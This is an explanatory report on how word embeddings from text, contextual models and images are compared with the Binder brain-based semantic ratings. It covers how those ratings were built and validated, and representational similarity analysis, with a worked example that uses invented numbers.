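# Comparing word embeddings with brain-based human ratings: what the vectors encode and where the comparison fails

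## What are word vectors, and why compare them with human ratings?

A word embedding, or word vector, is a list of numbers, typically a few hundred, that represents a word. A program learns the numbers from data, most often a large body of text, so that words people use in similar ways get similar lists. Word vectors became standard in software for search, translation and question answering in the 2010s, and the language models that followed still start by turning text into vectors. Nobody decides what the individual numbers should mean, so a vector for "dog" can work well in a translation system even when the system's makers have little idea what information about dogs it contains.

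One way to find out is to ask people about the same words and check whether their answers correspond to the vectors. In 2016 the neurologist Jeffrey Binder and colleagues published a suitable set of answers, the Binder norms. These are ratings of 535 English words, from 0 to 6, on 65 attributes that the researchers chose because brain research links each one to its own neural systems. *Decoding Word Embeddings with Brain-Based Semantic Features* (Chersoni, Santus and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a sample in which "dog" has 5.35 for vision and "love" has 0.79. For pleasantness, one of the emotion attributes, "love" has 5.48 and "dog" has 3.94. People know these things from having looked at dogs and loved someone. Comparing the ratings with the vectors tests whether vectors computed from text alone also encode these differences.

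### From text to vectors

All the text-based methods rest on the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words with similar meanings occur near similar words. For example, "dog" and "puppy" both occur near "leash" and "bark", while "algebra" rarely does.

The older family of methods counts. A program goes through the text and tallies, for each word, how often every other word falls within a small window around it, say two words to either side. Raw tallies are a poor guide, because "the" and "and" sit next to everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often two words meet with how often they would meet by chance:

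PMI(w, c) = log [ P(w, c) / (P(w) · P(c)) ]

Here P(w, c) is the share of all word-and-neighbour pairs that consist of w and c, and P(w) and P(c) are the shares of each word taken alone. If "leash" occurs near "dog" eight times as often as chance would give, the PMI is log 8; at chance level it is 0. Pairs that never occur together would have a PMI of minus infinity. *Matrix Factorization using Window Sampling and Negative Sampling for Improved Word Representations* (2016) explains that most applications therefore use positive PMI (PPMI), which replaces every negative value with zero. The table that Chersoni and colleagues built this way had some 345,000 columns. Singular value decomposition, a standard operation in linear algebra, then reduces each row to a few hundred numbers while losing as little of the table's information as possible.

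The newer methods learn word vectors by prediction. The best known is skip-gram, which *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) made faster and more accurate. Every word starts with a random vector. As the program moves through the text, it adjusts the current word's vector to better distinguish the word's real neighbours from a few words drawn at random (between 2 and 20, depending on the size of the corpus). "Dog" and "puppy" have similar neighbours, so training pulls their vectors together. Some relations between words also correspond to directions. The vector for "Madrid" minus "Spain" plus "France" is closer to the vector for "Paris" than to that of any other word, although the program was given no explicit information about capitals.

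GloVe, a third method, returns to counts over the whole corpus but learns its vectors by fitting them to those counts. In *GloVe*, Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014) motivate the method with an example from a corpus of six billion words. "Solid" was 8.9 times as likely to appear near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" was about twelve times as likely to appear near "steam" as near "ice". For "water" and "fashion", the ratio was close to one. These ratios capture how ice differs from steam. GloVe therefore fits the vectors so that the dot product of two words' vectors (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results) matches the logarithm of their co-occurrence count, after adding a constant for each word. Subtracting logarithms is equivalent to dividing, so the difference between the vectors for "ice" and "steam" encodes the ratios.

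Count-based and predictive methods are closely related. Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that skip-gram in effect compresses the PMI table, shifted by a constant. *Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings* (2024) describes this result alongside GloVe's connection to the same table. Any information a text vector contains about how a dog looks therefore comes from statistics about which words occur together.

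### One vector from many sentences

Skip-gram and GloVe give static embeddings, one vector per word. Later models such as ELMo and BERT give contextual embeddings, a new vector for each occurrence of a word, so "bank" has one vector in a sentence about rivers and another in a sentence about loans. Human raters give one score per word, so to compare contextual embeddings with the ratings, a researcher has to reduce each word's vectors to one.

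Such models are rarely trained on single words, so giving the model a word without context is unlike most of its training. Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020), in *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*, instead sampled sentences containing the word and averaged its vectors across them. These averages matched human judgements of word similarity better than the bare-word vectors and older static vectors did. On one standard test, a large BERT reached a correlation of 0.73, against 0.68 for skip-gram vectors. Vulić, Ponti and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics*, compared 10 and 100 sentences per word in six languages and found that using 100 improved the results very little.

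The choice of layer matters more. BERT passes a sentence through a stack of layers, each with its own vector for every word, and information about words in general is mostly in the lower layers. When Vulić and colleagues gave BERT words without any surrounding sentence, the average of the six lowest layers correlated at 0.56 with human similarity judgements, and the average of the six highest at 0.22. Chersoni and colleagues used the top layer, averaging over 1,000 Wikipedia sentences per word, so their results may understate BERT's performance. They may do so perhaps only slightly, because Bommasani and colleagues found that the best layer moves upwards as the number of sentences grows.

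*Exploring Category Structure with Contextual Language Models and Lexical Semantic Networks* (2023) points out that averaging has the drawback of mixing all the senses of a word, just as a static vector does. Binder's raters saw an example sentence that showed which sense to rate. For an ambiguous word, the rating and the vector may therefore describe partly different things, and some disagreement between them is not due to errors in the vector.

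### Vectors from pictures

An image vector comes from the same kind of averaging. In *Learning Image Embeddings using Convolutional Neural Networks for Improved Multi-Modal Semantics*, Kiela and Bottou (2014) took a neural network trained to sort photographs into 1,512 categories and removed its last layer, which names the category. The layer below turns any picture into 6,144 numbers. To make an image vector for "dog", they ran up to 1,000 pictures of dogs through the network and averaged the outputs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) did the same with another network and at most 100 pictures per word in *Investigating Inner Properties of Multimodal Representation and Semantic Compositionality*, whose comparison with the Binder norms comes up repeatedly below.

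In Kiela and Bottou's experiment, joining image vectors to text vectors raised the correlation with human judgements of relatedness from 0.62 to 0.72 for word pairs with pictures available. But this method requires pictures of each word, and abstract words such as "credibility" are hard to depict.

### Why nobody can read the numbers one by one

Suppose "dog" has the vector (3, 4) and "cat" (4, 3). Rotating the plane by 90 degrees changes them to (−4, 3) and (−3, 4). Every number is different, but the lengths of the vectors and the angle between them stay the same, as does anything a program computes from them. Training on co-occurrence determines how the vectors lie relative to one another, but not the orientation of the space.

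Zobnin (2017) points out in *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* that if a researcher trains the same model twice, the second set of vectors is roughly a rotated copy of the first, because of random starting values and other chance differences between runs. Even if someone worked out what the seventeenth number in each vector stood for, it would no longer stand for the same thing after the next run.

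A well-chosen rotation makes the axes somewhat easier to interpret. Zobnin rotated his Russian vectors so that the first axes carried most of the variation. Those axes stayed nearly the same across runs and grouped recognisable kinds of words, such as surnames or prepositions. But by his measure, the total interpretability of all the axes is the same under every rotation, so making some axes clearer makes others less clear. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, got further with independent component analysis, which looks for the rotation that makes the axes as statistically independent as possible. In their rotated space, "ferrari" is high on an axis for cars and on another for Italian things. Similar axes appeared in seven languages that they analysed separately, and in BERT and several image networks. These axes are an exception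 to the rule that the dimensions are opaque, but a person still has to label them by looking at the top words. Which axes appear also depends on the data, so there is no guarantee of one for brightness or pain.

To test whether word vectors encode brightness, a researcher needs outside information about which things are bright, such as human ratings. The researcher can then check whether words that differ in brightness also have vectors that lie far apart, or whether a formula can turn a word's vector into its brightness rating.

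### Distance, correlation and held-out words

Both routes need a few standard measures.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance | 1 minus the dot product divided by the product of the two lengths | (1, 2) and (2, 4) point the same way, so the distance is 0 |
| Euclidean distance | Square root of the summed squared differences | (1, 2) and (2, 4) lie √5, or about 2.24, apart |
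| Pearson correlation | How closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, from −1 to 1 | 1, 2, 3 against 10, 20, 60 gives 0.94 |
| Spearman correlation | Pearson correlation of the ranks | 1, 2, 3 against 10, 20, 60 gives 1, because the order is the same |
| Regression on held-out words | Fit a formula from vector to rating on some words, test it on others | Fit on every word except "dog", then predict the rating of "dog" |

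Cosine distance is the usual measure for comparing word vectors. Wang and colleagues use it for the vectors but use Euclidean distance for the ratings, because some words are rated zero on every attribute in a group, such as all the taste attributes. Cosine compares the directions of two vectors, and a list of zeros has no direction. The main step in representational similarity analysis is to correlate the distances between words in the vectors with the distances between the same words in the ratings.

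A linear regression predicts a rating by multiplying each number in the vector by a weight and adding up the products. The weights are fitted to words whose ratings are known. With 300 weights and only 534 words, an ordinary regression would on average account for more than half the variation in those words' ratings even if the vectors were random numbers, but it would be no use for predicting the ratings of new words. Chersoni and colleagues therefore left out one word at a time, fitted the regression on the other 533 and predicted the missing word's rating. In this test, predictions from random vectors had an average correlation of −0.01 with an attribute's ratings across words, as expected.

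### How much of meaning can language carry?

Earlier work suggests that the answer to the dog-and-love question is at least partly yes. In *Semantic Projection*, Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018) drew a line through the GloVe space from words like "small" and "tiny" to words like "large" and "huge", and measured where each animal fell along it. They did this for 52 combinations of a category and a feature, such as animals by danger or clothing by cost, and compared the positions with people's ratings. The median correlation was 0.47, or 0.61 after adjusting for disagreement among the raters. But the correlations varied widely, with 0.94 for the gender of first names and −0.15 for how expensive cities are. Text vectors contain only some of this knowledge, and a single overall score would not show which parts are missing.

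That unevenness is the interesting part for anyone trying to interpret language models. A vector's good performance on a task is only indirect evidence of what the vector contains. Neuroscience researchers also use word vectors to decode brain scans. Chersoni and colleagues warn that if nobody knows what the vectors contain, such work explains something unknown by something even less known.

The other reason to compare them is an older philosophical dispute over how symbols get their meaning. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem, which *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) explains with his example of a Chinese dictionary. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary can look up characters and find only more characters, without ever learning what any of them refer to. A program that has only text seems to be in the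 same position. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) surveys the replies. Bender and Koller hold that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. Piantadosi and Hill answer that meaning arises from how a system's internal states relate to one another, and that text can supply much of it. Lake and Murphy take a middle position. They hold that models trained on text come close to human judgements of word similarity but miss the perceptual content, goals and beliefs that words carry for people.

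People born blind are the closest human parallel to word vectors. They learn from language what animals look like, and they agree with sighted people on most dimensions, with colour the main exception. The parallel is imperfect because blind people can touch a dog and hear it bark, as *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025) notes.

Comparing vectors with human ratings can test the narrower claim about what information the vectors carry, but it cannot settle whether a vector means anything. Bender and Koller could accept a perfect match and still reply that the program had reproduced a pattern in human answers without connecting "dog" to dogs. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (Wang, Isola and Cheung, 2025) makes a similar comparison with a vision network in place of human raters. If the same items are close neighbours in the language model and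 the vision network, then text has carried some of the structure of the visible world. If Lake and Murphy are right, text vectors can come close to people's overall judgements of which words are similar and still do badly on how the things those words name look, sound and feel. Checking that takes ratings that score each sense, such as sight or hearing, separately.

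## What do the brain-based ratings measure?

The Binder norms record how strongly people connect a word with 65 kinds of experience, from brightness to fear. Binder, Conant and colleagues designed them as an alternative to the usual method of breaking a word's meaning into features such as "has wings" (*Toward a brain-based componential semantic representation*, 2016).

### The trouble with "has wings"

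The older approach describes a bird by its features: it has wings, feathers and a beak, it flies, and it lays eggs. Psychologists collect such features by asking people to describe things, merging answers that mean the same thing and counting how often each one comes up. Ken McRae and colleagues published the best-known collection in 2005. Wang and colleagues report that it contains 541 words and 2,526 features, such as "an animal" and "is fast".

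Binder and his co-authors object that "wings" is no simpler than "bird", because it is also a concept that people have to learn, and its features have further features in turn. A feature list also has no natural end, because there is always another part or action to add. The brain has no system for feathers, and it is hard to believe that it has one for every feature anybody could name. A feature list can therefore show which things are similar, but it cannot explain why the brain stores knowledge about birds in one place and not another, or how a child learns it.

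Asking people to list features also leaves gaps, since people describing dogs rarely mention that dogs have blood or can move. And a list doesn't show how much each feature should count. With enough weight on "has stripes", a zebra becomes similar to a barber pole. The Binder norms avoid both problems by asking about every attribute for every word and using the rating as the weight. A zebra and a barber pole would both score high on Pattern, but their ratings would differ widely on the attributes for body parts, living movement and paths through space.

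### Choosing 65 attributes

Binder and colleagues assumed that any kind of experience can contribute to a concept, including emotions, thoughts and a sense of time as well as sights and sounds. They used evidence from animal physiology, brain imaging and patients with brain damage to pick the kinds that probably have their own brain systems, large enough for a scanner to tell apart in a living person. They arrived at 65 attributes, called properties here, in 14 groups.

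| Property | Attributes |
|---|---|
| Vision | Biomotion, Body, Bright, Colour, Complexity, Dark, Face, Fast, Large, Motion, Pattern, Shape, Slow, Small, Vision |
| Somatic (bodily sensation) | Pain, Temperature, Texture, Touch, Weight |
| Audition (hearing) | Audition, High, Loud, Low, Music, Sound, Speech |
| Gustation | Taste |
| Olfaction | Smell |
| Motor (bodily action) | Head, Lower limb, Practice, Upper limb |
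| Spatial | Away, Landmark, Near, Number, Path, Scene, Toward |
| Temporal | Duration, Long, Short, Time |
| Causal | Caused, Consequential |
| Social | Communication, Human, Self, Social |
| Cognition | Cognition |
| Emotion | Angry, Benefit, Disgusted, Fearful, Happy, Harm, Pleasant, Sad, Surprised, Unpleasant |
| Drive | Drive, Needs |
| Attention | Arousal, Attention |

The focus on large brain systems explains some of the choices of attributes. There is one attribute for colour and none for red or green. In monkeys, the clusters of neurons that respond most to a particular colour are only 50 to 100 micrometres across, too small for a scanner to resolve. Size has two attributes because pictures of buildings and pictures of insects activate different parts of the visual cortex, even when the pictures are the same size. Movement has several attributes, including Motion, which depends mainly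 on an area called MT, and Biomotion, the movement of living bodies, which depends on a different area in the temporal lobe.

The Colour rating therefore measures how important colour is to a thing, not which colour it has. "Lemon" and "coffee" should score about the same. Two words can have identical ratings for vision even when the things they name look clearly different.

The less physical attributes have weaker support from neuroscience. In 2016 researchers did not know which brain systems represent when events happen or how long they last. Binder and colleagues included six basic emotions, among them anger and fear, but acknowledged that no emotion corresponds to a single brain region. They gave cognition only one attribute because imaging studies had not found separate brain systems for reasoning, deciding and holding things in mind.

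### Collecting the ratings

The 535 words consist of 434 nouns, 62 verbs and 39 adjectives. Of these, 242 came from a research programme funded by a US intelligence agency and were mostly concrete, so the researchers added 293 nouns to include more abstract ones. Even so, Wang and colleagues count 413 concrete words and 122 abstract ones. The set is also uneven across categories, with 30 animals and 20 musical instruments but only five verbs for abstract actions.

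The wording of the questions depended on the type of word. For nouns, each question began "To what degree do you think of this thing as", and the one for Taste ended "having a characteristic or defining taste?" The Taste question ended "being associated with tasting something?" for verbs and "describing how something tastes?" for adjectives. The researchers left out a few questions that made no sense, such as one about the visual complexity of a verb. Temperature, Texture and Weight each needed two questions, which is why some later papers count 68 features instead of 65. For Temperature, people rated how hot and how cold the thing was, and the higher answer became the rating.

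The raters were 1,743 people with US addresses on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In each session, a person rated one word on all the attributes, with an example sentence to show its sense. For each attribute, they chose a number from 0 ("Not At All") to 6 ("Very Much") or clicked "Not Applicable". The researchers warned raters that some questions would be almost nonsensical, such as whether a shoe is an event with a predictable duration. They later changed every "Not Applicable" to 0, so a zero can mean either that a thing lacks the attribute or that the question does not fit the word.

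Some people on such sites click at random. To catch them, the researchers correlated each session's ratings with the average ratings for the same word and discarded sessions that correlated below 0.5, about 7 per cent of the total. That left an average of 28.6 sessions per word. In these, the mean correlation between one person's ratings of a word and the group's average was 0.785.

The 0.785 correlation measures agreement about a word's whole profile of 65 ratings, so it doesn't show how reliable the ratings are for any single attribute. Much of that agreement comes from obvious ratings, since nearly everyone will give "shoe" a zero for Taste and Speech. If raters agreed perfectly on 64 attributes and answered at random on Sad, the profile correlation could still be close to 1, even though the Sad ratings would not show which words are sad. Removing the sessions that agreed least also raised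 the figure.

The difference can be large. Qiu, Hsu and Chersoni (2023), in *Collecting and Predicting Neurocognitive Norms for Mandarin Chinese*, collected ratings of Mandarin translations of the words in the original norms and trained models to predict them. A model given only random numbers as input still predicted profiles that correlated at 0.51 with the real ones, presumably because most words' profiles resemble the average profile. But for single attributes compared across words, its correlation was −0.02.

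So 0.785 gives little idea of how reliable the ratings for any one attribute are. Measuring that requires comparing raters' scores for the attribute across many words. Reliability matters because noise in the ratings limits how well any vector can match them, though averaging over about 29 people makes the published ratings less noisy than any one person's.

### What the profiles contain

The table below compares the ratings quoted earlier for "dog" and "love" with the average ratings of four groups of words. A program clustered the words into these groups using only their ratings.

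| Word or group | Vision | Pleasant |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 5.35 | 3.94 |
| love | 0.79 | 5.48 |
| Festive events (party, festival) | 4.56 | 4.41 |
| Verbal events (debate, testimony) | 1.41 | 1.78 |
| Positive emotion (joy, gratitude) | 1.52 | 4.71 |
| Negative emotion (jealousy, guilt) | 0.75 | 0.28 |

Abstract words also have high ratings on some attributes. "Agreement", for example, has low ratings for the senses but high ones for social interaction, communication and consequences. As a group, abstract nouns had higher ratings than concrete nouns on attributes of time, cause, social life and emotion. The two groups differed on 57 of the 65 attributes.

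Some of the attributes overlap. Binder and colleagues measured this with mutual information, which on their scale runs from 0 for unrelated attributes to 1 for identical ones. The average over all pairs was only 0.049, but Pleasant and Happy reached 0.643, and the researchers suggest that one of the two could be dropped. Caused and Consequential scored 0.312, and Taste and Smell scored 0.264. A factor analysis, which looks for a smaller number of underlying dimensions, found 16 that account for 81 per cent of the variation in the ratings of nouns and verbs. Binder and colleagues kept all 65 attributes for their other analyses because they took the remaining variation to reflect the real complexity of what people know about words.

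These 16 dimensions do not match the 14 properties, because attributes from different properties vary together. Colour, Pattern and Shape belong to vision, but they vary with Texture and Weight, which are bodily sensations. Face and Body also belong to vision, but they vary with Speech from audition and Human from the social group. A vector that mainly encoded whether a word refers to a person could therefore partly match the ratings for vision, audition and social life, even though these properties are scored separately.

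Binder and colleagues also made an early comparison between the ratings and text vectors from latent semantic analysis (LSA), an older method that counts how often each word occurs in each document and compresses the resulting table. They computed the similarity between every pair of the 434 nouns, once from the ratings and once from the LSA vectors. The two sets of similarities correlated at 0.31, so the ratings and the text vectors agreed only modestly on which nouns are alike.

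The ratings also separated categories such as animals and vehicles more sharply than LSA did. For each noun, the researchers compared its similarity to nouns in its own category with its similarity to all the others, and expressed the gap in standard deviations (a measure called Cohen's d). The average gap was 2.64 for the ratings and 1.09 for LSA.

This shows that the ratings reflect familiar categories, but it is weaker evidence that they capture meaning better. The researchers had sorted the nouns into categories themselves, and some attributes are almost category labels. A Music scale, for example, would be expected to separate 20 musical instruments from everything else. More impressively, "camel" and "horse" were next to each other among the animals, although no attribute measures whether people ride them. Both scored high on Lower limb and Benefit.

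The clusters did not, however, separate fruit and vegetables from manufactured foods such as cheese. Binder and colleagues also doubt that their attributes can capture the meaning of "male", which applies to animals, plants and electrical connectors, because people's experiences of these have almost nothing in common.

### Larger and narrower sets of ratings

The main practical limit of the Binder norms is their size. The Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms, which Dermot Lynott and colleagues published in 2020, cover 39,707 English words, more than seventy times as many, but have only 11 scales. Six are for the senses, including interoception (sensations inside the body), and five are for actions with the hand, mouth, foot, head and torso. None covers space, time, social life or particular emotions. *The Primacy of Experience in Language Processing* (Fernandino and Conant, 2023) also describes the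 head scale as hard to interpret, because "wink" scores high on it, but so do "thinking" and "brainpower".

In 2023 Shaonan Wang and colleagues, who had made the 2017 comparison with the Binder norms, published ratings of 17,940 Chinese words on six broad properties: vision, motor action, social content, emotion, time and space. The dataset covers more of Binder's range than the Lancaster norms do, but it has only one rating for vision, where Binder has 15.

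If the Binder attributes reflect brain systems that everyone shares, speakers of different languages should give similar ratings. The Mandarin ratings of Qiu and colleagues correlate with the English ones at 0.68 on average within a word and 0.59 within an attribute. That is fair agreement, given that each Mandarin word had only 15 raters and translation shifts some meanings. But as with the rater correlations, the within-word figure is probably more inflated.

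### Do the ratings predict brain activity?

"Brain-based" describes how Binder and colleagues chose the attributes. The ratings themselves are answers to written questions, not measurements from brain scans. Several groups have used functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity, to test whether the ratings correspond to anything in the brain.

In most of these experiments, a participant reads words in the scanner, and the researchers measure how similar the activity patterns are for each pair of words. If the ratings reflect how the brain organises meaning, words with similar ratings should produce similar patterns.

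Tong, Binder and colleagues (2021), in *A Distributed Network for Multimodal Experiential Representation of Concepts*, had 19 people read 242 of the words six times each and think about their meaning. They then compared the ratings on all 65 attributes with activity in a small patch around each of 64,984 points on the surface of the brain. The patches that matched were in parts of the temporal, parietal and frontal lobes of both hemispheres, mostly in regions that combine information from several senses. A second experiment with different people, words and tasks found the same network. The result therefore supports the profile as a whole, but it does not show that, for example, the Bright ratings correspond to activity in a brain system for brightness.

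This more specific kind of evidence exists for a few attributes. Binder and colleagues describe an experiment in which people in a scanner read 900 nouns and decided whether each was concrete. Ratings of colour, visual motion, shape, sound and manipulation were each related to activity in a distinct network. Most of the 65 attributes have not been tested individually in this way.

The more useful experiments for this report's question compare the ratings directly with text vectors. In 2022 Leonardo Fernandino and colleagues made this comparison for two large sets of nouns, using 48 of the Binder attributes. According to Fernandino and Conant, the ratings explained everything that skip-gram or GloVe vectors could explain about the similarities between brain patterns, plus a further 17 per cent of the explainable variance (the part that is not noise). They found no sign that the brain patterns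 contained information captured only by the text vectors.

Carota, Nili and colleagues (2023), in *Experientially-grounded and distributional semantic vectors uncover dissociable representations of conceptual categories*, got a more mixed result. They reanalysed scans of 23 people reading 96 words, half for actions and half for animals, food and tools. Instead of the Binder norms, they used ratings of similar properties, such as colour, sound and bodily action. For object words, the ratings matched activity in two regions towards the back of the left hemisphere, but GloVe vectors did not. For action words both matched, and across all the words GloVe matched activity in left frontal and anterior temporal regions. So text vectors may reflect something about how the brain handles words that the ratings miss. The ratings, words and task all differed from Fernandino's, so it is hard to say which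 difference matters.

The ratings also did better in a smaller experiment. In *Concept-Level Semantic Representations Remain Decodable in Chronic Post-Stroke Aphasia*, Swiderski, Bohland and colleagues (2026) showed 57 pictures to eight healthy adults and six people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. In the healthy group, the 48 Binder attributes correlated with the brain patterns at 0.13 on average, against 0.08 for skip-gram and 0.05 for GloVe. Only the correlation for the ratings was statistically significant, and it barely fell when the researchers controlled for the other models. The ratings had the same average correlation in people with aphasia, but it was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

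A correlation of 0.13 is small, though the scans are noisy. In a related test, a program used the ratings to match two brain patterns to two pictures. It was right 69 per cent of the time for healthy adults, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and did much better for people whose scans were more consistent. The participants silently listed features of each picture during the scan, which may have helped a model built from such features.

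In all these comparisons, the ratings may do well simply because they come from people thinking about meaning, whichever scales the researcher chooses. Fernandino and Conant, who both worked on the Binder norms, addressed this with a behavioural experiment. People recognise a word slightly faster if a word with a similar meaning has just flashed up, an effect called priming. The researchers measured the strength of priming for 210 nouns in 31 people and tested which set of ratings or vectors best predicted it. For comparison, they included 12 rated features that do not clearly correspond to major brain systems.

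The 48 attributes accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in average priming. The 12 control features also predicted priming better than chance, but not as well as the 48 attributes. Having fewer scales probably does not fully explain the gap, because nine of the Lancaster scales also predicted priming better than the 12 controls when the researchers analysed each participant separately. The choice of scales therefore seems to matter. However, seven of the 12 control features, including Path, Dark and Happy, share their names with attributes in the Binder norms, which makes them awkward controls. Seven years later, two of the scientists behind the norms no longer considered every one of the 65 attributes clearly tied to a brain system.

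### Do raters answer from experience or from language?

A rater who gives "peacock" a high score for Colour may be remembering a peacock they have seen, or drawing on what they have read and heard about peacocks. In the second case, both the rating and the text vectors come from language, so a good match between them would be less surprising.

Ratings from people who have been blind from an early age can help test this. In *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, Speed, Poort and colleagues (2025) asked 17 early-blind and 17 sighted Dutch speakers to rate 100 nouns for six senses, from 0 to 5. The average vision rating was 4.09 in the blind group and 4.36 in the sighted group, and the difference was not statistically significant. With so few people, the study could have missed a small real difference, but the blind participants clearly knew which things people know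 by sight.

The wording of a question affects what its ratings measure. The Lancaster norms ask how far "you" experience something by seeing. Speed and colleagues asked how far "people" do, because they expected blind participants to answer 0 throughout if the question was about themselves. Most of Binder's questions about how things look are closer to the "people" wording. Someone who has never seen a lemon can still say that lemons have a characteristic colour. For nouns, though, the general Vision question asks about something "you" can easily see, and many questions outside vision are also personal, including those for Practice, Self, Needs and most of the emotion attributes. Still, a person with no visual experience can answer many of the visual questions sensibly, so the objection is at least partly right.

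Sighted raters do not necessarily answer this way. People can acquire the same knowledge in different ways, and there are signs that this affects their ratings. In the Dutch experiment, blind participants rated touch higher than sighted participants did (3.35 against 2.74), and this held for every category except animals. There would be little reason for such a gap if everyone relied only on what they had heard and read.

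Knowledge that comes without sight is also less detailed. Speed and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which blind and sighted people agreed that elephants are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. In another experiment, most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables but did not use colour to sort them. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind people listed fewer perceptual features of animals than sighted people did. The Binder questions are too coarse to pick up much of this, because someone asked whether each animal is large could give both a bear and a cow a high score without knowing which is larger.

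Brain imaging suggests that people can arrive at similar answers in different ways. According to *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*, blind adults' brains respond differently to words like "rainbow", which name things they cannot perceive, than to abstract words like "freedom". They also respond differently to "rainbow" than to "rain", which a blind person can feel and hear. A blind and a sighted rater might give "rainbow" the same score for Colour, and a reader could not tell from the score that only one of them had seen a rainbow.

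Binder and colleagues accept that people learn much of what they know through language, but hold that such knowledge still rests indirectly on experience, because the language refers to things that somebody has experienced. Whether or not one accepts that view, one can use the ratings as a record of what people know about how things look, sound and feel. If a text vector matches the Vision ratings, it encodes some of that knowledge, which blind people also acquire partly from language.

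## How are two sets of dissimilarities correlated?

No single number in a word vector corresponds to a known attribute such as Bright or Motion, so researchers cannot correlate the vectors directly with the ratings. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) instead compares the distances between words. If "dog" is close to "horse" and far from "idea" in both the vectors and the ratings, the distances among those three words follow a similar pattern, even though they are computed from different dimensions.

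Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, introduced the method for brain research, which has the same difficulty. A unit in a computer model of vision has no known counterpart among the neurons of a brain. Kriegeskorte (2009), in *Relating population-code representations between man, monkey, and computational models*, points out that even two members of the same species are unlikely to match neuron for neuron. But a model and a brain can respond to the same pictures, and each set of responses gives a table of distances between the pictures. The two tables have the same rows and columns, so researchers can compare them without matching units to neurons.

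The underlying idea is older. In 1970, Shepard and Chipman described a "second-order isomorphism", in which the relations among mental representations mirror the relations among the things they represent. Ecologists have correlated distance tables since Mantel described a test for this in 1967, for example to check whether nearby sites have similar species.

In *Higher-order Comparisons of Sentence Encoder Representations*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2019) applied RSA to BERT and ELMo. They found that readers looked longest at the sentences whose similarities to other sentences differed most across BERT's layers. They prefer RSA to trained probes for comparing whole representations, partly because it has nothing to train and so cannot overfit. That is an advantage with only 535 rated words.

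### A worked example

A program first computes the distance, usually the cosine distance, between the vectors of every pair of words. It then computes the Euclidean distance between the two words' ratings on all the attributes of one property. If the property has only one attribute, this is the absolute difference between the two ratings. Finally, it correlates the two sets of distances. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n words, so the 535 words of the Binder norms give 142,845 pairs. Repeating the last two steps for each of the 14 properties gives 14 correlations for the same vectors.

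In this invented example, four words each have one rating for vision and one for social life. The vision ratings are 5.4 for "dog", 5.8 for "car", 0.8 for "love" and 0.3 for "idea". The social ratings, in the same order, are 2.0, 0.5, 5.0 and 2.6. The table shows the resulting differences next to made-up text distances, with the rank of each (smallest first) in brackets.

| Pair | Text distance | Vision difference | Social difference |
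|---|---|---|---|
| dog–car | 0.70 (3) | 0.4 (1) | 1.5 (2) |
| dog–love | 0.60 (2) | 4.6 (3) | 3.0 (5) |
| dog–idea | 0.85 (6) | 5.1 (5) | 0.6 (1) |
| car–love | 0.80 (5) | 5.0 (4) | 4.5 (6) |
| car–idea | 0.75 (4) | 5.5 (6) | 2.1 (3) |
| love–idea | 0.55 (1) | 0.5 (2) | 2.4 (4) |

When there are no ties, the Spearman correlation over N pairs is

ρ = 1 − 6Σg² / [N(N² − 1)]

where g is the gap between a pair's two ranks. For text and vision the squared gaps add up to 12, so ρ = 1 − 72/210 = 0.66. For text and social life they add up to 46, and ρ is −0.31. More than half of that 46 comes from "dog" and "idea", which are the furthest apart in the text vectors but have nearly the same social rating. These invented vectors therefore follow vision much better than social life.

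### Choices that change the result

Cosine distance suits word vectors because it ignores their length, which partly depends on how common a word is. It works badly for the ratings. It can't be calculated for a word whose ratings are all zero, which led Wang and colleagues to use Euclidean distance. It also ignores how high the ratings are overall, so a word with 1 for both Bright and Colour would be at distance zero from a word with 6 for both. For a property with one attribute, such as taste, any two words rated above zero would be at distance zero, even if one was "lemon" and the other named something with only a trace of flavour.

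The choice of correlation also matters, though less in the example. Text distances and rating distances have no common unit, so one set can predict only the ratios or the ranks of the other, as Diedrichsen (2020) notes for brain data. Pearson correlation assumes a linear relationship between the two sets. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, see little reason to expect one in general and recommend ranks. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte, in *Representational models*, agree that ranks are the cautious choice, but warn that they can miss differences between models that Pearson would detect. In the four-word example, Pearson gives 0.60 for vision and −0.17 for social life, the same order as before but with a smaller gap. Wang and colleagues report a "Pearson rank correlation coefficient", so it is unclear whether they used Pearson or a rank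 correlation.

Ties can also distort a comparison between properties. Most words name things with little or no taste, so many pairs have a taste distance at or near zero. Nili and colleagues tested the effect of ties on simulated brain data, where they knew which model had produced the data. Spearman correlation ranked two simplified models above the true one. Both sorted the pictures into categories and predicted equal distances for many pairs. Kendall's tau-a, which measures how consistently the distances in two tables follow the same order, ranked the true model first. Spearman could similarly overrate a property with many tied distances compared with one that has finer gradations. Tau-a takes much longer to compute, however.

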